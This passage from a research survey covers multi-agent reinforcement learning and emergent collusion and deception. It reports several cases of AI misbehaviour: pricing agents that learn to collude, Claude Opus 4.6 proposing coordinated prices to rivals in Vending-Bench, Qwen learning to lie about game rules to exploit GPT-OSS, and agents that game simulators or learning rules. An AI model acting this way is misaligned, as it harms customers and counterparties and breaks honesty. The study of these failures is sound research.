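When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra reward terms, the benefit disappeared. An ordinary agent in Harvest takes an apple now and suffers from the empty patch much later, so it struggles to connect the two. Without the delay, these terms penalise overharvesting almost at once. Adding the same fairness penalty to a single score at the end of the run would change the incentives but probably lose most of this help with credit assignment.

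### Rewards for influence

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for changing what other agents do. The reward has no fairness term. To calculate the bonus for an agent, Alice, the program compares the probabilities of another agent Bob's next action, given what Alice just did, with their average over everything Alice might have done. The bonus is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

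Suppose Alice goes left or right equally often, and Bob goes the same way as Alice 90% of the time. On average, Bob goes each way half the time. If Alice goes right, its bonus is

0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.37

If Bob ignores Alice, the bonus is zero.

In one Cleanup run, an agent with the influence bonus moved only to get apples. Agents at the river could therefore tell from its movements that apples had grown, and they responded. In a simpler test, one agent could free another from a box or eat apples. Agents with the bonus opened the box in 88% of runs, while ordinary agents never did.

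Jaques and colleagues compared several versions with the results of Hughes and colleagues. The figures are the collective reward at the end of training:

| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, estimated with the agent's own model of the others | 392 | 588 |

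Every alternative beat the purely selfish reward. Inequity aversion tripled the selfish result in Cleanup and raised it by 55% in Harvest. The best influence method reached 4.4 times the selfish result in Cleanup and 2.2 times in Harvest, but a different method was best in each game. Influence methods beat inequity aversion in only three of the six comparisons.

The scores are also better than typical, because Jaques and colleagues report the best settings from a random search, with five repetitions each. In Harvest, they excluded repetitions in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Such failures raise the group's total because fewer agents deplete the orchard, so a high total does not prove that the agents are cooperating.

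The main objection to this line of work is that the reward itself favors cooperation. An agent that loses points for being ahead has a direct reason to share, so its sharing doesn't show that selfish agents can learn to cooperate. Jaques and colleagues make a related complaint that earlier social rewards were designed for a particular game or required agents to see each other's scores. Their own bonus for influence is less open to the objection because, as they acknowledge, influence can also be hostile. But they chose the bonus's weight by picking the one that gave the highest collective reward, so some of the cooperation came from that choice.

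A developer who only wants cooperative agents can reward the desired behavior directly, as long as the reward specifies it correctly. That is harder for good conduct in an open-ended task than for a rule like "share the apples". LOLA leaves the reward unchanged and changes the learning rule instead.

### Blending individual and team reward

Jaques and colleagues also tested an even more direct method, adding η times the sum of the other agents' rewards to each agent's own. The best value of η was 0.85 in both games, and group totals rose. But in Cleanup, no successful group had a positive score for every member. Some agents cleaned while others ate, which is the efficient arrangement if no agent's reward depends much on who gets the apples.

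OpenAI Five, a system that played the five-against-five video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in 2019, used a similar blend with a different purpose. OpenAI called the setting *team spirit*, written τ:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

If one hero earns 5 points and its four teammates earn nothing, the average is 1. At τ = 0.2, that hero gets 4.2 and each teammate gets 0.2. At τ = 1, all five get 1. The value of τ also determines which selfish moves increase a hero's reward. If a move earns a hero 1 point but lowers its teammates' total by 2, the team's average falls by 0.2 and the hero's reward changes by (1 − τ) − 0.2τ, which is positive only if τ is below 0.83.

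The five heroes win or lose together, so OpenAI wanted full team spirit in the end, but it began training with a lower value and raised it later. The lower value helps with credit assignment early on, because a hero learns to fight and collect resources more easily when its reward reflects its own actions, without noise from four other beginners. Once it has those skills, the team reward can teach it when to give up its own points to help the team win.

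### Hide-and-seek

Competition can push agents to learn skills that nobody specified. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could move objects and lock them in place. The hiders had the first 40% of each run to prepare, without any reward. At each step after that, every hider got 1 point if no seeker could see any of the hiders and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. No agent earned points for touching an object.

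| Runs so far, roughly | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the shelters on top of boxes |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building a shelter |

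Each new strategy made the opponents' old one inadequate, so the teams kept setting each other new problems, a sequence Baker and colleagues call an *autocurriculum*. With the smallest batches of experience, training never reached the ramp defence, and with less random variation in the layout, fewer strategies appeared. Hiders also learned to divide the work, and teams of three locked 36% more boxes than a lone hider when defending against surfing.

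Box surfing works because the simulator lets an agent push itself in any direction, even when it isn't standing on the ground. A seeker on top of a box can therefore grab the box and push itself along, and the box moves with it. Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp defence to be the final stage. In a companion blog post, OpenAI described other physics exploits. Some hiders pushed ramps out of the play area, and some seekers ran a ramp into a wall at an angle that launched them into the air. Hiders could also grab a box and keep running away with it, until the researchers added a 10-point penalty for straying too far.

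Hiders learned to counter box surfing because it lost them points. Competition gives agents a reason to counter exploits that hurt them, but not exploits that hurt only the designer. If both teams could have raised their scores by crashing the simulator, neither would have learned to prevent it.

### AlphaStar's league

The hide-and-seek agents moved from one strategy to the next, but learners in competitive games can also cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes how AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, addressed this with a *league* of opponents. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, which gave it a head start over most agents of the time. Its main reward came only at the end of the run: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for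 a loss.

The league contained three kinds of learner:

- *Main agents* trained against themselves and past members of the league, and met the opponents that beat them most often.
- *Main exploiters* trained only to beat the main agents, and so looked for their current weaknesses.
- *League exploiters* looked for strategies that worked against the league as a whole.

The program regularly saved copies of all three with fixed weights and added them to the pool of opponents. An exploiter could be useful even if its winning trick would fail against anyone else, because the main agents then had to learn a defence. The league differs from a plain pool of past opponents by including exploiters, which supply attacks that the main agents might never have tried on each other. AlphaStar eventually ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

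### Partners from outside the training group

A group that does well together may have learned conventions that work only within it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always cooperate get the best possible joint result, but either would score nothing against a stranger that always defects, and their training scores would not reveal this. Hughes and colleagues point out that their agents with the guilt term are easy to exploit, and that cooperation in Cleanup required nearly all agents to have it.

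In Melting Pot, a DeepMind test suite from 2021, researchers train a group of agents in one environment and then place some of them among unfamiliar agents with fixed weights. Only the trained agents are scored. The unfamiliar agents may be cooperative, selfish or willing to reciprocate, and the trained agents may be in the majority or the minority. Across more than 80 scenarios, standard training methods had weaknesses that did not show in their training scores. An agent can fail by letting unfamiliar agents exploit it or by not cooperating with those that offer to cooperate.

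### Which findings carried over to language models

Like small networks, language models have tended to become selfish when trained as naive learners. Piche and colleagues' result is stronger in one respect, because some of their models lost cooperative habits that small networks may never have discovered. Opponent shaping has also carried over to language models, in the form of Advantage Alignment.

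SPIRAL showed that a language model can learn from competitive self-play, but no experiment with language models seems to have reproduced the long sequence of strategies seen in hide-and-seek or tested a full league with both kinds of exploiter.

The work on social rewards has only a loose counterpart in research on language models. Yu and Li added a signal for influencing other players, but they used it to improve play in hidden-role games, not to make selfish agents cooperate. Nobody seems to have tested the inequity-aversion formula as a training reward for language models, or checked whether scarcity makes them more aggressive, as Leibo and colleagues found with small agents. A developer could check the latter by varying how much computing time or how many tools a group of agents has to share. Research on small agents continues, and *SocialJax* (2025) provides a newer set of sequential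 social dilemmas for it. Researchers now also use the simple Q-learners of the 1990s as stand-ins for the programs that companies use to set prices.

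## Simulated markets and fuel prices: collusion that nobody programmed

Economists took up the Q-learner because pricing has benchmarks for collusion that Gathering and Cleanup lack. They can use customers' demand and sellers' costs to calculate the prices that competing sellers and a monopolist would charge, then measure how far a learned price has moved from the competitive price towards the monopoly price. This has made pricing the best-studied case of learned collusion, in which customers are the third party harmed.

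### A market with known answers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two programs, here Alice and Bob, set prices at the same time, period after period. Each unit costs its seller $1. The share of customers who buy from Alice is

e^((2 − Alice's price) ÷ 0.25) ÷ (1 + the same expression for Alice + the same expression for Bob)

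The 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. With 100 potential customers per period, the formula gives these profits:

| Alice's price | Bob's price | Alice's profit | Bob's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| $1.65 | $1.92 | 41 | 20 |

The competitive price, $1.47, is the Nash equilibrium when the sellers meet once. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge $1.92. A seller profits immediately by undercutting a rival who charges $1.92, so the market is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many possible moves. By the folk theorem's reasoning, the threat of permanent competition can sustain the monopoly price if sellers give the next period's profit a weight of at least about 0.4, and Calvano and colleagues used 0.95.

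They measured collusion with an index, the *profit gain*:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0% under competition and 100% under perfect collusion. If both sellers charged $1.75, for example, each would earn 31.7, for a profit gain of (31.7 − 22.3) ÷ (33.7 − 22.3) = 82%.

Each program could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. It remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so it could face 225 situations. It kept 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. After every period, it updated one estimate using the same Q-learning rule that Sandholm and Crites used, with its profit as the reward. In the main experiment, the step size was 0.15.

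The programs began by choosing prices at random and did so less and less often. The chance of a random price fell to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. The programs started with no information about how demand worked, had no instructions to cooperate, and could not communicate.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of 10,000 combinations of step size and exploration. The average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90% and was 85% in the main experiment. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Unequal costs and random changes in demand lowered it somewhat. It fell the most, to below 60%, when a competitor entered and left the market at random.

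### The forced price cut

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since programs that failed to learn might also charge too much. So Calvano and colleagues let each pair finish learning, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and watched the response.

When one program cut its price, the other lowered its own by about 13% in the next period, whatever the size of the cut. If both had settled at $1.78, for example, the other program would drop to roughly $1.54. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods. The cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3–4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

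After a small price cut, both programs dropped their prices below the level of the cut before they recovered. This is especially telling evidence of punishment, which has to reduce the profit of the program that made the cut. A system that merely drifts back to its resting point would have no reason to move further away first.

Two control experiments support the same conclusion. Programs without memory, which cannot punish anyone, had only modest profit gains. Programs that gave the next period's profit a weight of 0.35 had a profit gain of 16%, and the spacing of the available prices could account for up to 12 percentage points of that.

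None of the pairs learned to punish permanently. The programs explored at random so much that one would soon have set off the punishment by accident and trapped them both. Instead, in 92% of the simulations, the pair returned to its usual prices from all 225 possible situations. Those prices are an attractor of play between the finished strategies, which is separate from the attractor of the training that produced the strategies.

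### What carries over to a reward at the end

These programs receive a reward every period and learn in a single market that has no last period. If they instead received an end-of-run reward equal to the discounted sum of their profits, the incentives to collude would be the same, but learning to collude would probably be much harder. A program that cuts its price loses 3–4% of its discounted profit, and an algorithm that gives every price in a run the same advantage would have to detect that loss among the effects of all the other prices.

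A known last period could also undermine the collusion. Calvano and colleagues' programs see only the previous two prices, so they cannot learn to undercut only at the end, but a language model could because it can count the periods. The form of the score also matters, because shared high prices would earn neither seller anything if each one's final score were its own profit minus its rival's.

### Slow learners, fragile designs and linked errors

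The most practical objection is that the programs learn too slowly. With mid-range values for step size and exploration, they needed 850,000 periods on average, which would take about eight years in a shop that changed its prices every five minutes. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) say that this long and costly training is one barrier to real use and that another is how easily competitors could exploit the programs, citing den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel among others.

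Calvano and colleagues reply that profits rise well before learning is complete, and that firms can train their programs before deployment. They tested the second point by pairing trained programs with partners they had not trained with. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so the programs had learned to collude mainly with one particular partner. The gain then recovered to slightly below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. As for exploitation, the finished programs were close to their best replies and lost only about 0.2% of their payoff on average. It is an open question whether a rival could exploit them while they are still learning.

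Another objection is that the result depends on the algorithm. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, among others, for the finding that even a different exploration rule can change the outcome. According to Fish and colleagues, Asker and his co-authors also found that Q-learners behaved quite differently once they had the information that lower prices sell more. The 10,000 combinations only partly answer this objection, because they are all versions of the same algorithm.

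Policy-gradient methods, which are used to train language models, may behave differently from Q-learning. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports, in a review of earlier work, that policy-gradient learners can converge to the competitive outcome in some markets where firms choose quantities. The result holds only under suitable assumptions about the market and the feedback, but it is a reason not to assume that every learner will collude.

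High prices can also come from linked errors, without any punishment. Suppose Alice and Bob happen to raise and lower their prices together. Each then earns 34 at $1.92 and 22 at $1.47, and learns that the high price is better. Neither learns that cutting its price alone would earn 41. Keppo and colleagues mention this general kind of mechanism, which Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. Calvano and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learners restricted output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory.

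The forced price cuts and the control experiments are good evidence that linked errors don't explain the main result. About half the pairs in the main experiment had also reached an exact Nash equilibrium, so neither program in those pairs could have earned more by changing its strategy alone. Customers pay more in both cases, so the distinction matters mainly for predicting whether the high prices will last. Linked errors should disappear once a competent rival tries a lower price on its own.

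In a separate article on competition policy, Calvano and colleagues say that algorithmic collusion is a real risk, but that its seriousness is still hard to assess. Simulations cannot establish how serious the risk is, because they don't show what happens when real firms use pricing software.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations used it or when they had started, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in several measures of each station's pricing. About 30% of the stations changed abruptly in more than one measure within four weeks, mostly in mid-2017.

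Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when it already expects higher profits, for instance if a nearby rival is about to close. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an *instrument*, a factor that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margins. A chain is unlikely to introduce the software everywhere because one station's rival is closing.

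Assad and colleagues reported in a 2021 version of the study that adoption raised margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, only at stations with competitors. In local markets with two stations, a 2020 working paper found that margins did not change when one station adopted and rose 28% when both did. For a station earning 8 cents per litre, the increase would be about 2 cents.

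The pattern fits collusion better than a general improvement in pricing. Software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors. But nobody observed the software, so the study cannot show whether it learned to punish price cuts. The method may also have misclassified some stations, and a headquarters that bought the software may have changed other things at the same time.

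Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, summarised the study cautiously in 2023, saying that adoption "may have softened competition". Their article also discusses collusion among firms that use the same vendor's software. In that case, the vendor could coordinate its customers' prices without any of the programs having learned to collude.

### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the long learning period. Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used, in runs of 300 periods. In each period, each model received up to 100 periods of price and profit history, along with notes it had written for itself. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, but was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was also a language model.

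The weights stayed fixed throughout, so any adaptation came from the history and the notes. These experiments therefore test how a language model behaves in a market after its earlier training, not what it would learn from a reward.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. In the first, they repeated that profit was the primary goal. In the second, they encouraged exploration and mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both versions led to prices and profits above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A business owner could easily have written either version without thinking of collusion. The main result also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

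To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set prices about 4 cents higher on average, for a product that cost $1. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The procedure also erased the model's other notes, but that alone can't explain why prices rose in one case and fell in the other. What the models wrote about avoiding price wars was part of the cause, but it is uncertain how much of the gap between the competitive and actual prices it explains.

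The evidence that the models punished price cuts is weaker than for Q-learners. With the profit-focused instructions, a 10-cent price cut by one seller was followed, on average, by a cut of only about 1 cent by the other in the next period. Under the demand formula, a seller that cut its price from $1.80 to $1.70 for one period would gain about 2.8 per 100 potential customers and then lose about 1 over the following periods. A response that mild would not deter price cuts, although an average over ordinary price changes may hide a stronger reaction to a large cut. Fish and colleagues did not report a test with a forced price cut like the one Calvano and colleagues used.

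The agents could communicate only through their prices. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending-machine business, sellers could also send messages. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

### When high prices broke down

Keppo and colleagues tested whether such collusion survives when the sellers differ. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters and ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run. They made a seller patient or short-sighted by stating in its prompt how much weight to give future profits.

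The table gives the average prices once all sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 periods. The profit gains follow from the demand formula if every seller charges the average price.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 91% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 49% |
| Two patient, one of which cannot see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 36% |
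| Two patient, with 32 and 14 billion weights | $1.78 | 87% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 100% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 57% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion considerably. The seller with full information at first tried higher prices, but its rival kept charging about $1.60, so the informed seller settled slightly below that. A difference in model size only slowed the process, which took 458 periods instead of about 195. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one gradually learned to follow.

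Three sellers colluded perfectly by this measure, since a monopolist that owned all three would charge exactly $2.00. Coordination was less stable with five sellers, and prices did not converge within 1,000 periods. Keppo and colleagues put these prices only 3% above the competitive level, but they compare every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31 for five sellers. The lowest price in the five-seller market averaged $1.51 at the end, 15% above that.

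Language models also failed to settle on a common price with Q-learners. Keppo and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the algorithms, because a Q-learner cannot interpret a language model's attempts to signal cooperation. Another possible reason is that the Q-learners had trained with other Q-learners. When Calvano and colleagues paired Q-learners that had not trained together, the profit gain also collapsed at first, and a thousand periods would leave little time for it to recover.

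A smaller test with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, casts some doubt on how fragile collusion is. Two patient sellers charged an average of $2.31, 57% above the competitive price. When one seller was short-sighted, the price fell to $2.00, which Keppo and colleagues count as weaker collusion. But $2.31 is so far above the monopoly price that the patient pair lost most of its customers. By the demand formula, its profit gain was only 14%, while the mixed pair's was about 96%, close to the maximum.

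An instruction to avoid collusion had a much larger effect on GPT-5-mini. Two patient sellers that received it charged about $1.04, barely above cost and well below the competitive price, so the instruction led to excessive price-cutting rather than ordinary competition. A firm would have little reason to include such an instruction, and regulators might be unable to check whether it had.

### Prohibition and enforcement in a quantity market

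In experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion between two language models. The models sold several products in a *Cournot market*, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The models could collude by dividing the market, with each concentrating on different products so that they rarely competed.

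The experiments covered six pairings of models, three of which combined two different models, and compared three sets of rules over 90 runs each. Under the first, the models simply pursued profit. The second added a written ban on collusion to the prompt. The third used what Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call a *governance graph*, a public list of permitted states, violations, penalties and ways to return to good standing. A program called the Oracle looked for signs of coordination in the public market results. Another, the Controller, applied the listed penalties and kept a permanent log. Neither program directly changed the models' production decisions.

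Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules (about 45) and 5.6% of the runs with enforcement (about 5). Average severity on the researchers' scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban alone produced no reliable improvement.

The contrast with GPT-5-mini could come from the models, the wording or the type of market, since the two studies differ in all three. Penalties have a clearer effect on incentives, because they make collusion less profitable even for a model that ignores the ban. But the Oracle can penalise only the patterns it recognises, so training a model on its profit after penalties would reward it for finding forms of collusion that the Oracle misses.

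## Experiments that trained language models on their own payoffs

The language models that set prices in simulated markets had fixed weights. Experiments that update the weights provide the most direct evidence on training language models together. Piche and colleagues ran the most complete study, training several open models in Trust-and-Split and two other games of ten rounds each.

### Dilemmas in disguise

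The simplest of these games is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The game probably appeared in the models' training text, so Piche and colleagues removed its name and labelled the two actions A and B. A model could still recognise the game from its payoffs, but it could no longer tell from the labels which action was cooperative.

*Split No-Comm* is a bargaining game without messages. In each round, two agents, Alice and Bob, divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 points apiece to each agent. Both agents see all the values, which always conflict for some of the items. Each agent claims a quantity of every item, under the same splitting rule as in Trust-and-Split.

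Suppose hats are worth 10 to Alice, balls are worth 10 to Bob, and everything else is worth 1. A cooperative agent claims all the items it values more, none of the items the other agent values more, and half of the rest. A greedy agent claims everything.

| Claims | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperative | 105 | 105 |
| Alice greedy, Bob cooperative | 111.7 | 53.3 |
| Both greedy | 60 | 60 |

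Across all the values the program can assign, two cooperative agents earn an average of 127.5 points each per round, and two greedy agents earn an average of 82.5 each. As in Trust-and-Split, an agent never earns less by claiming too much.

### The slide into greed

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Each model played against copies of itself, and a multi-agent version of GRPO updated it on its own payoffs. In all three games, models from every family ended up with the payoffs that greedy agents get when they play each other. The agents in Split No-Comm made the highest possible claim for every item, even those they hardly valued. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

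The models reached this result in different ways. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above the greedy payoff of 1 point and drifted down to it. Their higher initial payoffs are weak evidence of a cooperative habit, because two players choosing by coin toss would average 2.25 points.

The two splitting games are a better test. An item in these games is worth 5.5 points on average to whoever receives it, so agents that ignore the values when making claims cannot outscore greedy agents in the long run. The Qwen models scored above the greedy level for a while, so they had begun to leave items to the agent that valued them more, but further training undid this. The Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved straight to greedy play, so training had little cooperation to remove in these games.

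Playing against a copy might seem to favour cooperation, since Bob learns whatever Alice learns. Naive training misses that connection. If both copies cooperate with probability p in one round of the prisoner's dilemma, each expects

1 + 3p − p²

At p = 0.5, this rises at a rate of 2 as p increases, so both copies would gain by cooperating more. But the algorithm holds Bob's policy constant, so it follows the negative slope calculated earlier and makes both copies less cooperative.

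### Deceiving a stronger model

Greedy agents do much better against a trusting partner than against one another. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 17 times as many weights. GPT-OSS's weights stayed fixed, and it ran with low reasoning effort. Qwen did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to earn more than its opponent, and the gap kept growing. These results are averages over three training runs.

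One of Qwen's methods was to lie about the rules of rock-paper-scissors. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, for example, it would tell GPT-OSS that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to Qwen and GPT-OSS should claim fewer. GPT-OSS accepted such messages. In one transcript, it reasoned about the arithmetic and did not consider whether Qwen might be deceiving it.

The same kind of model had been truthful about its hand when it trained against copies, probably because a greedy copy claims everything regardless of the message, so lying doesn't increase the model's payoff. Lying does increase it when the partner adjusts its claims to the message. Honest messages are therefore not evidence that training has made a model honest in general, since the model may start lying once that raises its payoff.

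Qwen began to profit against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model run with low reasoning effort, after about 150 steps. Piche and colleagues ran this experiment only once because it required about 56 hours on one graphics processor and $300 in OpenAI fees. That is still a small expense for anyone who wants to exploit a particular commercial agent and can play against it thousands of times. The experiment does not show that larger models are defenceless in general, because a model that reasoned for longer might have recognised that rock beats scissors.

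### Cooperators that reward their exploiters

A direct remedy is to reward each agent with the sum of both agents' points. In the prisoner's dilemma, switching from defecting to cooperating then raises an agent's reward from 5 to 6 if its partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if its partner defects, so cooperating is the best move against any partner.

In Trust-and-Split, agents with this reward averaged 49.9 points per round with each other, almost the maximum of 50. When Piche and colleagues paired them with greedy agents from naive training, the cooperative agents earned 17.5 and the greedy agents 50.6. An honest agent that claimed all ten coins whenever it held the winning hand would have earned 25 against the same greedy agents, so the cooperative agents apparently gave away coins even in rounds when the coins were worth most to them.

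This weakness matters little if the agents only ever work with one another. A developer that controls the whole team can use a shared reward and accept that its members would be bad at dealing with agents outside the team. The same training would be a poor choice for an agent that negotiates with other companies' agents.

### How Advantage Alignment rewards and punishes

The other remedy keeps each agent's selfish reward and changes the learning rule. *Advantage Alignment* is a form of opponent shaping that avoids the second derivatives that make LOLA hard to use on large models. The naive update multiplies the gradient for Alice's move by Alice's advantage. Advantage Alignment multiplies it by

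credit in round t = A_t + β × γ × B_t × S_t

where

- A_t and B_t are the advantages of Alice and Bob in round t;
- S_t = γA_(t−1) + γ²A_(t−2) + … is the sum of Alice's past advantages, in which recent rounds count for more;
- β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is the discount factor.

The update favours moves that help Bob if Alice has done well so far (S_t is positive) and moves that hurt him if she has done badly (S_t is negative).

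Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 for the prisoner's dilemma. With these settings, suppose that cooperating in round three has an advantage of −0.5 for Alice and +2 for Bob, and defecting has the opposite values. If Alice's first two advantages were both +1, S_3 is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and the added term for cooperating is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.71 = 1.54.

| Alice's first two rounds | Credit for cooperating | Credit for defecting |
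|---|---|---|
| Good (+1 and +1) | +1.04 | −1.04 |
| Bad (−1 and −1) | −2.04 | +2.04 |
| Either, under naive training | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The naive update makes defection more likely whatever happened before. Advantage Alignment makes cooperation more likely after good rounds and defection more likely after bad ones, which is the basic pattern of tit-for-tat. The update is calculated from both agents' advantages, so the training program must have access to both agents' rewards. After training, an agent can play using only what it sees in the game.

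The value of β has to fit the game. If it is too low, agents become greedy, as they do under naive training. Piche and colleagues found that agents trained with a high β could game the learning rule by making their own advantages negative, which raised the added term because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The researchers settled on 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split, in each case the lowest value they tried that reliably kept agents from becoming greedy.

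### How the trained agents fared with different partners

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment eight times in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with one another and with a partner that always cooperated. Against a partner that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected. The table gives average points per round in the other two games, with each pair of scores in the same order as the agents' names. In Split No-Comm, the cooperative and greedy agents followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperative agents were trained on summed rewards and the greedy agents on separate rewards.

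| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two cooperative agents | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Greedy and cooperative | 141.7 and 68.3 | 50.6 and 17.5 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Greedy and Advantage Alignment | 86.5 and 82.0 | 30.0 and 26.2 |
| Cooperative and Advantage Alignment | 102.7 and 134 | 37.1 and 44.9 |

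A partner of an Advantage Alignment agent earns the least by being greedy, more by cooperating unconditionally and the most by using Advantage Alignment itself. By contrast, being greedy earns the most against an unconditional cooperator. The researchers kept the weights of Advantage Alignment agents fixed and trained new agents against them with ordinary GRPO. These payoffs explain why the new agents' rewards, over all eight repetitions taken together, converged to those of cooperation, although the same algorithm had taught Qwen to deceive GPT-OSS.

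Advantage Alignment's 109.8 points in Split No-Comm are 86% of the maximum, which overstates how much the agents cooperated because greedy agents already get 65%. The method closed about 61% of the gap between greed and full cooperation in Split No-Comm and 63% in Trust-and-Split.

Unlike strict tit-for-tat, these agents also take advantage of partners who always cooperate, earning 134 points to the cooperator's 102.7. A trusting customer would get a worse deal from them than another Advantage Alignment agent would.

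A written instruction was less effective. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained exactly what that meant in each game. The model roughly followed the strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, but the instruction did not produce robust cooperation in the splitting games.

### Failed repetitions and the parts that mattered

Much of the shortfall comes from repetitions that failed completely. In each splitting game, two of the eight repetitions ended near the greedy payoff. The overall averages imply that the other six averaged about 93% of the maximum. In the prisoner's dilemma, one repetition was unstable.

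Piche and colleagues describe the failed runs as greedy equilibria, but they also found a technical fault in them. The software that generated text and the software that trained the model came to assign different probabilities to the same output. The updates then went wrong, and the models increasingly failed to follow the required format. It is therefore unclear whether these runs settled on greedy behavior because training favored it or got stuck there because the updates were faulty.

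The full method also included a pool of earlier versions, which supplied the opponent in half of the games, and a baseline that compares runs with identical random draws, so that a lucky hand in Trust-and-Split is not mistaken for good play. The researchers removed one part at a time and ran the training three times for each version of the method. The figures are average points per round.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
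|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No pool of earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between identical draws | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

With the pool but without the added term, the agents became greedy in every repetition, as the earlier calculation for pools of past opponents predicts. With the term, training needed the pool in Split No-Comm but not in Trust-and-Split. Without the comparison between identical draws, learning in Trust-and-Split stalled near the original model's behaviour. That model's average payoff happened to be close to the greedy payoff, so it would have been impossible to tell from the score alone whether the agents had become greedy or learned nothing.

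### Run length and the timing of the score

Backward induction predicts that cooperation breaks down if both players know which round is last, but Piche and colleagues mention in a footnote that using fixed rather than random run lengths made no noticeable difference in training.

The likely explanation for naive learners is that they never reached the kind of cooperation that knowing when the game ends would destroy. They became greedy because greedy play earned a higher reward in the current round against their partners, which is also true when the end is random.

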